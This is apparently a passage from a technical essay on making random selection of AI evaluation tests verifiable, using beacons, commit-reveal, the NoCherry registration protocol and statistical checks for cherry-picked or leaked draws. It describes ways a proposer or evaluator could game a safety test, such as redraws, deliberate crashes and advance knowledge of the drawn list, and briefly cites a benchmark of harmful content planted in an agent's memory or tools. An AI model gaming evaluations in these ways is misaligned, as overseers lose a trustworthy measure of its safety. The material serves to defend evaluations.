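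For a public leaderboard, the easiest solution is to set one deadline and use one beacon round for all entrants, for example every week. Everyone then faces the same tests, which makes the comparison more precise. If two models each have a true score of 80% and each is tested on its own random draw of 100 tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 5.7 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be luck. On shared tests, the difference usually varies less because some tests are hard for both models.

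A leaderboard that only needs others to be able to repeat its selection might use a fixed seed, but this gives up unpredictability, and a beacon value would be just as easy to repeat. The organisers of the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a contest for another type of solver, used the number 2026 as the seed and published their selection files, according to CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* (2026).

If the models on the leaderboard run on their developers' own servers, the organisers should add a secret to the beacon value so that developers can't compute the list during the run. The organisers also need to limit how much they reveal about a secret pool, since an unpredictable draw doesn't stop entrants from learning the tests over many weeks.

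A regulator's audit has to satisfy both the company, which may suspect the regulator of targeting it, and the public, which may suspect the regulator and the company of colluding. Combining a beacon value with a secret the regulator has committed to addresses both concerns. The company can check afterwards that the regulator didn't pick the tests, and the people who run the beacon can't sell the tests to the company because they don't know the secret. When the result decides whether a major product can go on sale, using two beacons is worth the extra risk of delay.

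Regulators may also want to check risky items more often without showing how they assess risk. NIST outlines a method for this, based on a project by the University of Chile's beacon to select government officials for financial audits. The auditor commits to each official's private details and to a risk score computed from them, and scales the scores to add up to 1. Suppose three officials have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first is assigned the range from 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.8, and the third 0.8 to 1. If the beacon value gives 0.62, the auditor selects the second official and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the scores follow the published formula and that 0.62 falls in that official's range. The same method would work for drawing a single test, but drawing several needs a rule for repeats.

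Two parties who distrust each other can combine commit-reveal with a beacon. They commit to numbers a and b, open both by a deadline, and use a beacon round due after it:

Z = Hash(S || a || b || R)

If the beacon is honest, the party that opens last doesn't yet know the seed, so it gains nothing by refusing to open. If one party learns R early from an accomplice at the beacon, it still can't know the other's number when it commits to its own. But it could wait for the other party to open, compute the seed, and then refuse to open. The proposer should therefore open last, and S should count the proposer's refusal as a failure, as in plain commit-reveal.

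If the two sides can't agree on any beacon, they can use commit-reveal alone with the same order and penalty, or meet and roll dice. Both methods also work in a sealed test room without internet access, where a beacon value would have to come through a relay that one side might control.

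## Checking a draw afterwards, and handling one that fails

A relying party may want to check a draw years later, when the evaluator's website has changed and the people who ran the tests have left. That works only if the evaluator saved the right records on the day and gave copies to others. An outsider can then go through the draw in the order in which it should have happened:

| Check | Records needed |
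|---|---|
| 1. The evaluator published S before anyone could know the seed | S, with a timestamp or receipt from someone independent |
| 2. The candidate and the pool match the hashes in S | The candidate, and the pool or the commitments to its items |
| 3. The random value is genuine and comes from the source named in S | The complete beacon round, the dated openings of a commit-reveal, or the in-system party's opened secret or proof |
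| 4. S and the random value give the published seed | The seed |
| 5. The seed and the rule give the published list | The drawing program and the list of drawn tests |
| 6. The tests that ran are the ones the holder committed to | The drawn tests and their salts |
| 7. Every drawn test has a result | All results, including crashes and repeated runs |
| 8. Nobody made another draw for this candidate | A complete list of statements, kept by someone else |

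The first check matters most, because checks 2 to 7 would still succeed if the evaluator had reworded S after seeing the random value.

Public files are not always enough to check a draw. If the candidate runs on the proposer's own servers, outsiders can't confirm that the tested version was the one in S. If the pool is private, the holder has to keep the salts as well as the tests, because nobody can open a commitment without its salt.

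Check 5 requires the exact program as well as the seed. *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* (2016) recommends the same for elections in that Australian state, where the law requires some random choices during the count. Anyone could in principle repeat those choices if officials published the seed, the details of the pseudorandom generator and the source code of the counting software. Officials would first publish the full file of votes, then generate the seed in public, for example with dice.

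### A draw with outside timestamps

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, published enough records for outsiders to repeat most of these checks on a real draw. The study tested whether the format of an instruction affects the programs that language models write from it. A single pulse from NIST's beacon assigned the two formats within each of 16 pairs.

Panossian first put the plan, the software and the rules for failures into a sealed file that named the pulse. A commercial timestamping service signed the file's hash together with the time, 17:33:22 UTC on 7 August 2026. The pulse appeared at 19:28:00, almost two hours later. Panossian also sent the hash to OpenTimestamps, which records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, so the date doesn't depend on one company.

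The assignment came from hashing the sealed file's hash together with the pulse. The resulting hash begins with 5007 in hexadecimal, which is 0101 0000 0000 0111 in binary, and each of these 16 bits settled one pair. Anyone can repeat the calculation from public values.

Panossian's instructions for outsiders follow nearly the same order as the table. They start with the sealed plan and its timestamp, go on to the pulse and the assignment, and end with the hashes of the result files. Panossian acknowledges that none of this could expose an experimenter who secretly made extra requests to the models. Check 8 has the same problem, because the person who made an extra draw can leave it out of the record.

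### Registration with several servers

NoCherry, a protocol from the company Forest AI, tackles this problem for private benchmarks. It builds on a proposal by Wohnig and colleagues, in which contributors publish hashes of their tests and answers, and others later inspect a random subset. Karamuk and colleagues designed NoCherry to show that the holder of a benchmark did not hand-pick that subset. It works as follows:

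1. The holder makes a salted hash of every item and signs a commitment that lists the hashes, the share of items to open and the current round of the drand beacon.
2. The holder sends the commitment to several independent servers at once. Each server records the time of arrival.
3. A later drand round determines which items the holder must open. Each server computes the list and returns a signed receipt.
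4. The holder opens those items. Anyone with the receipts and the opened items can check them offline, even after the servers have closed.

The servers don't communicate with one another, so they need a rule that makes them all use the same round. Without that rule, each server might use the first round after the commitment arrives. If the commitment reached one server just before a round and another just after it, the two servers would draw different samples, and the holder could show whichever looked better.

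NoCherry's anchor rule prevents this. The holder writes the current round number, a, into the signed commitment, and every server draws with round a + 2. Suppose round a appears at 12:00:00. The network publishes every three seconds, so round a + 2 appears at 12:00:06. A server accepts the commitment only if its own clock reads at least 11:59:59 and less than 12:00:05. A server that receives it later must reject it and may not choose another round. The cutoff is one second before the draw to allow for slow clocks. If a clock is one second slow and reads 12:00:04.9, the real time is 12:00:05.9, which is still before the draw.

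The round number doesn't prove when the holder signed, because anyone can work out future round numbers. A dishonest server could also register a commitment after the draw and backdate it, and its receipt would pass every check. The relying party therefore names the required servers in advance and demands a receipt from each. Backdating then works only if all of them are dishonest. Karamuk and colleagues admit that assuming one honest timestamp comes close to assuming what they want to prove. They suggest adding an outside timestamp in future, much as Panossian did.

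### One draw per name

A holder could still register five commitments to the same items, each with a different salt, and show only the one with the best draw. To prevent this, the relying party and the holder agree beforehand on a name for the audit, made up of the holder's public key, a title and a number. An honest server registers only one commitment under each name. Sending different commitments to different servers doesn't help the holder, because no single commitment would collect all the required receipts.

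The holder could also abandon a draw. The beacon is public, so as soon as round a + 2 appears, the holder knows which items it must open, before the relying party has seen any receipt. If the list includes bad items, the holder can claim that a server didn't respond and ask to start again under a new name.

The relying party can check this story by asking every required server what it registered under the old name:

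- If any server has a commitment with the holder's signature, that commitment is the audit. The holder must supply all the receipts and open the drawn items, or it fails.
- If the servers have two different commitments under the name, the holder fails.
- If every server answers and none has a commitment, the holder may use a new name.

Servers can't use this rule to frame a holder, since an entry without the holder's signature doesn't count. But an honest holder fails if one server registers the commitment and another is really out of order. The relying party also has to ask the servers before they delete the old commitments.

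The rule doesn't cover names the relying party never asks about. Creating a key is free, so a holder with many keys could have many draws. In the planned first use, a video benchmark run jointly by several institutions, each institution gets one invited account. NoCherry depends on this kind of outside control over who may register.

### Tests of the anchor rule

Karamuk and colleagues tested the rule with three servers on a local testbed and drand's live beacon. They sent each commitment to all three and deliberately spread out the arrival times:

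| Time between first and last arrival | Trials with different rounds, no anchor | Immediate submissions accepted, anchor set with the client's clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 0.5 s | 7 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 1 s | 19 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 1.5 s | 30 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 2 s | 42 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 2.5 s | 53 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| 3 s | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Without an anchor, the servers disagreed in a share of trials roughly equal to the spread divided by three seconds. In 208 of the 211 trials where they disagreed, their samples also differed.

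With the anchor, 630 trials produced 1,890 submissions, and the servers accepted 807 of them. Every accepted submission used round a + 2, and no two accepting servers disagreed. The acceptance rate was low mainly because two-thirds of the trials included a deliberate delay of one to six seconds.

The servers accepted only 70% of immediate submissions when the client relied on a public relay for the current round, because the relay often lagged behind. They accepted 97% when the client also calculated the round from its own clock and used the later of the two.

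The share of complete trials matters more, because the relying party wants a receipt from every server. With the relay's round, 39 of 70 trials were complete, and with the clock, 126 of 140 were. In the other 14 clock trials, some but not all of the three servers had a commitment. Under the rule for abandoned draws, an honest holder would have failed all 14. These trials occurred only when arrivals were at least 2.5 seconds apart. Using a later round than a + 2 would give slow submissions more time.

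The developers made these measurements themselves and didn't test long-distance delays or drifting clocks. The trials used an earlier version of NoCherry's file format with the same anchor rule, and nobody has put the current version into regular use. The results show that the software followed the rule, but not whether the operators of real servers would record times honestly.

The checks take little computing time. For a pool of 100,000 items, a laptop verified a receipt in 119 milliseconds and 10,000 opened items in about a third of a second. The commitment takes up about 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes in all.

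### Adapting NoCherry to the choice of tests

NoCherry guards against a holder who wants a few opened items to make the whole pool look good. When an evaluator tests a candidate, the proposer gains from an easy draw, and the evaluator may want an easy or a hard one. The registered file should therefore be the full statement S, including the candidate's hash, and both sides should sign it so that neither can start a draw alone or later deny taking part.

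A draw's name should identify the proposer, the purpose and the attempt, as in "Company X, safety test, attempt 1". It should not be the candidate's hash, because the proposer could then get a new name, and so a new draw, by making a trivial edit to the candidate.

The deadline can also be longer. When an evaluation takes hours, registration doesn't need to finish within six seconds, so S can name a round ten minutes ahead. This removes most of the failures in the trials.

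In NoCherry, the holder opens the drawn items for inspection. An evaluator runs the drawn items on the candidate, and may prefer to open them only to an auditor so that the pool lasts longer. Karamuk and colleagues count a drawn item as failed if the holder doesn't open it, but a missing test result may be the fault of either side, so S needs rules for it.

### Rules to write down before the draw

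| Event | Rule in S |
|---|---|
| The beacon is late | Wait for the named round. Use the substitute source only if the operators announce that the round will never appear. |
| The evaluator's computer misses the round | Fetch the same round later. |
| A drawn test turns out to be broken | Someone who hasn't seen the candidate's answer decides whether to replace it with the next item in the shuffled order. |
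| A run crashes | Count a failure if the candidate could have caused the crash. Otherwise repeat the same test and keep both records. |
| A result is missing | Repeat the same test on the frozen candidate. If the proposer prevents this, count a failure. |
| Someone finds an error in the calculation | Correct it with the same seed, if the complaint arrives before the deadline in S. |

All these rules keep the original seed, and most also keep the original list. Whoever decides whether a test is broken shouldn't know the candidate's result on it, because a friendly evaluator would otherwise look for faults only in the tests that the candidate failed. For the last rule, Eastlake suggests giving the community about a week to repeat the calculation, after which the selection is final.

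Leaving out unfinished runs can raise a candidate's score. Suppose it passes 80 of 100 drawn tests, fails ten and crashes on ten. Its score is 80% if crashes count as failures, but 89% if the evaluator leaves them out. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 328 test cases to check whether harmful content stored in an AI agent's memory or tools affects its later work. It reports unfinished runs separately, without scoring them, and never treats them as safe. This may be enough for comparing agents in research, but a proposer who needs to pass could exploit it by causing crashes deliberately.

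The evaluator should also limit repeated runs, because a model that fails a test half the time has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two runs. The evaluator should repeat a test only if the fault occurred before it saw an answer, or if S requires the repeat regardless of the answer.

### Unplanned redraws

If S has no rule for a problem, the evaluator can decide whether the problem is serious enough to justify starting again with a new seed, and by then it usually knows the draw and perhaps the results.

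The excuse doesn't even have to be false. Suppose each of 100 tests has a 1% chance of a technical fault. At least one fault will occur in 63% of draws, so the evaluator will usually have a genuine reason to start again. If a friendly evaluator uses that reason only when the candidate has failed, and redraws at most once, a candidate with ten faults in a pool of 1,000 escapes with probability

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.63 × 0.35 ≈ 0.49

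instead of 0.35. Each redraw would look reasonable on its own. An outsider would have to notice that the evaluator ignored the same kind of fault whenever the candidate passed.

Eastlake considers an unforeseen failure of a random source the worst case, because the administrator must either use arbitrary judgement or rerun the selection with new sources. If the published figures are merely ambiguous, he advises choosing a reasonable reading of them, since announcing new sources at that stage could arouse suspicion.

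Panossian's study shows how hard it is to avoid new draws even with strict rules. The plan allowed six hours to obtain the named pulse, permitted only one download of it, and ruled out any substitute or second attempt. If anything went wrong, the trial had to stop. Panossian nevertheless sealed the study four times:

- The first attempt ended before its pulse appeared, because the software couldn't find a file.
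- In the second, the computer went to sleep 29 minutes before the pulse and woke after the deadline.
- In the third, the pulse assigned the formats and the models answered all 320 requests, but the next program couldn't run.
- The fourth ran to completion.

The first failure was harmless because nobody could have known the pulse. The second is harder for an outsider to judge because the pulse was public. An experimenter could have read it on another device and woken the computer in time only if the assignment was convenient. A rule to fetch the same pulse later would have removed this choice. In the third case, the experimenter had both the assignment and the models' answers, and outsiders have to trust that no one analysed them before giving up.

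Nothing suggests that Panossian chose among the draws. Panossian wrote and timestamped an account of each failure before starting the next attempt. The final result was also negative, which someone searching for a favourable draw would be unlikely to report. Panossian also points out a subtler problem, that knowledge from the abandoned attempts could have influenced the design of the last one.

The fourth attempt had a smaller accident. Three of the 640 program runs in its second stage stopped because a routine check of the timestamps took more than 30 seconds. Panossian repeated those three runs, and another repetition gave identical output. The timeouts occurred before the software had read any data from the affected samples, so the repeats probably did no harm. But the plan required every sample to succeed on its first attempt, and the software marked the stage invalid. Panossian decided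 afterwards to report it as valid. The hypothesis had already failed in the first stage, so this decision couldn't make it pass. For future studies, Panossian recommends specifying in advance how many repeats to allow after a technical failure.

If a redraw is unavoidable, the evaluator should publish both draws and keep the first draw's results in the assessment. A proposer then gains nothing from spoiling a bad draw, since the failures that draw revealed still count.

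### Signs of a compromised draw

A draw can pass all the formal checks even if someone leaked the list. The clearest warning is when a system scores much higher on the drawn tests than on a later run of the whole pool.

Suppose a candidate passes 97 of 100 drawn tests, and a full run later shows that it passes 820 of the 1,000 tests in the pool. The standard error for a draw of 100 from this pool is 3.6 points, so a first score of 85 would be unremarkable. A score of 97 is about four standard errors too high, and a fair draw would give 97 or more about once in 480,000 times.

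The gap alone doesn't show what went wrong. The evaluator should look separately at how the drawn tests and the other 900 came out in the full run:

| Drawn tests, second run | Other tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 80% | Someone chose a favourable draw, or the proposer knew the list |
| 82% | 82% | The candidate or the test conditions changed between the runs |

In the first case, if unrelated models also do unusually well on the drawn tests, someone probably selected easy ones. If they don't, the proposer may have prepared for that list or tried many draws to find one that suited this candidate.

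Small leaks are visible only over many evaluations. A gain of 2 points on one draw could easily be chance. An average gain of 2 points over 25 independent draws is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would produce only about three times in a thousand.

An evaluator can also compare the lists of tests from different draws. Two fair draws of 100 tests from 1,000 share ten on average, and fewer than one pair in 2,000 shares more than 20. An overlap that large suggests a poor random generator or a selector who favours certain tests. This comparison is most useful for an in-system party whose draw nobody can recompute.

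Many registrations for nearly identical candidates or pools may be a sign of grinding. NoCherry's receipts can make them easier to spot because each one includes the number of commitments the server holds under the same key and title.

Abandoned draws can also provide evidence. If the seed came from a public beacon, anyone can still compute the abandoned list from S and the named round, and the evaluator can run the frozen candidate on it. Suppose five candidates each had an even chance of passing any draw, and all five passed the replacement draw but fail the abandoned one. If the draws were abandoned for honest reasons, the chance of this result is (1/4)^5, or about 1 in 1,000.

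S should state that a failed check voids a pass, so that the evaluator can't explain the problem away. A new evaluation then counts as a second attempt and needs a larger draw. To keep a ten-fault candidate's total chance of escaping at 5%, the evaluator should draw 308 of the pool's 1,000 tests in each of the two attempts, compared with 258 for a single attempt. If the proposer may have seen the whole pool, a larger draw won't help and the evaluator needs new tests.
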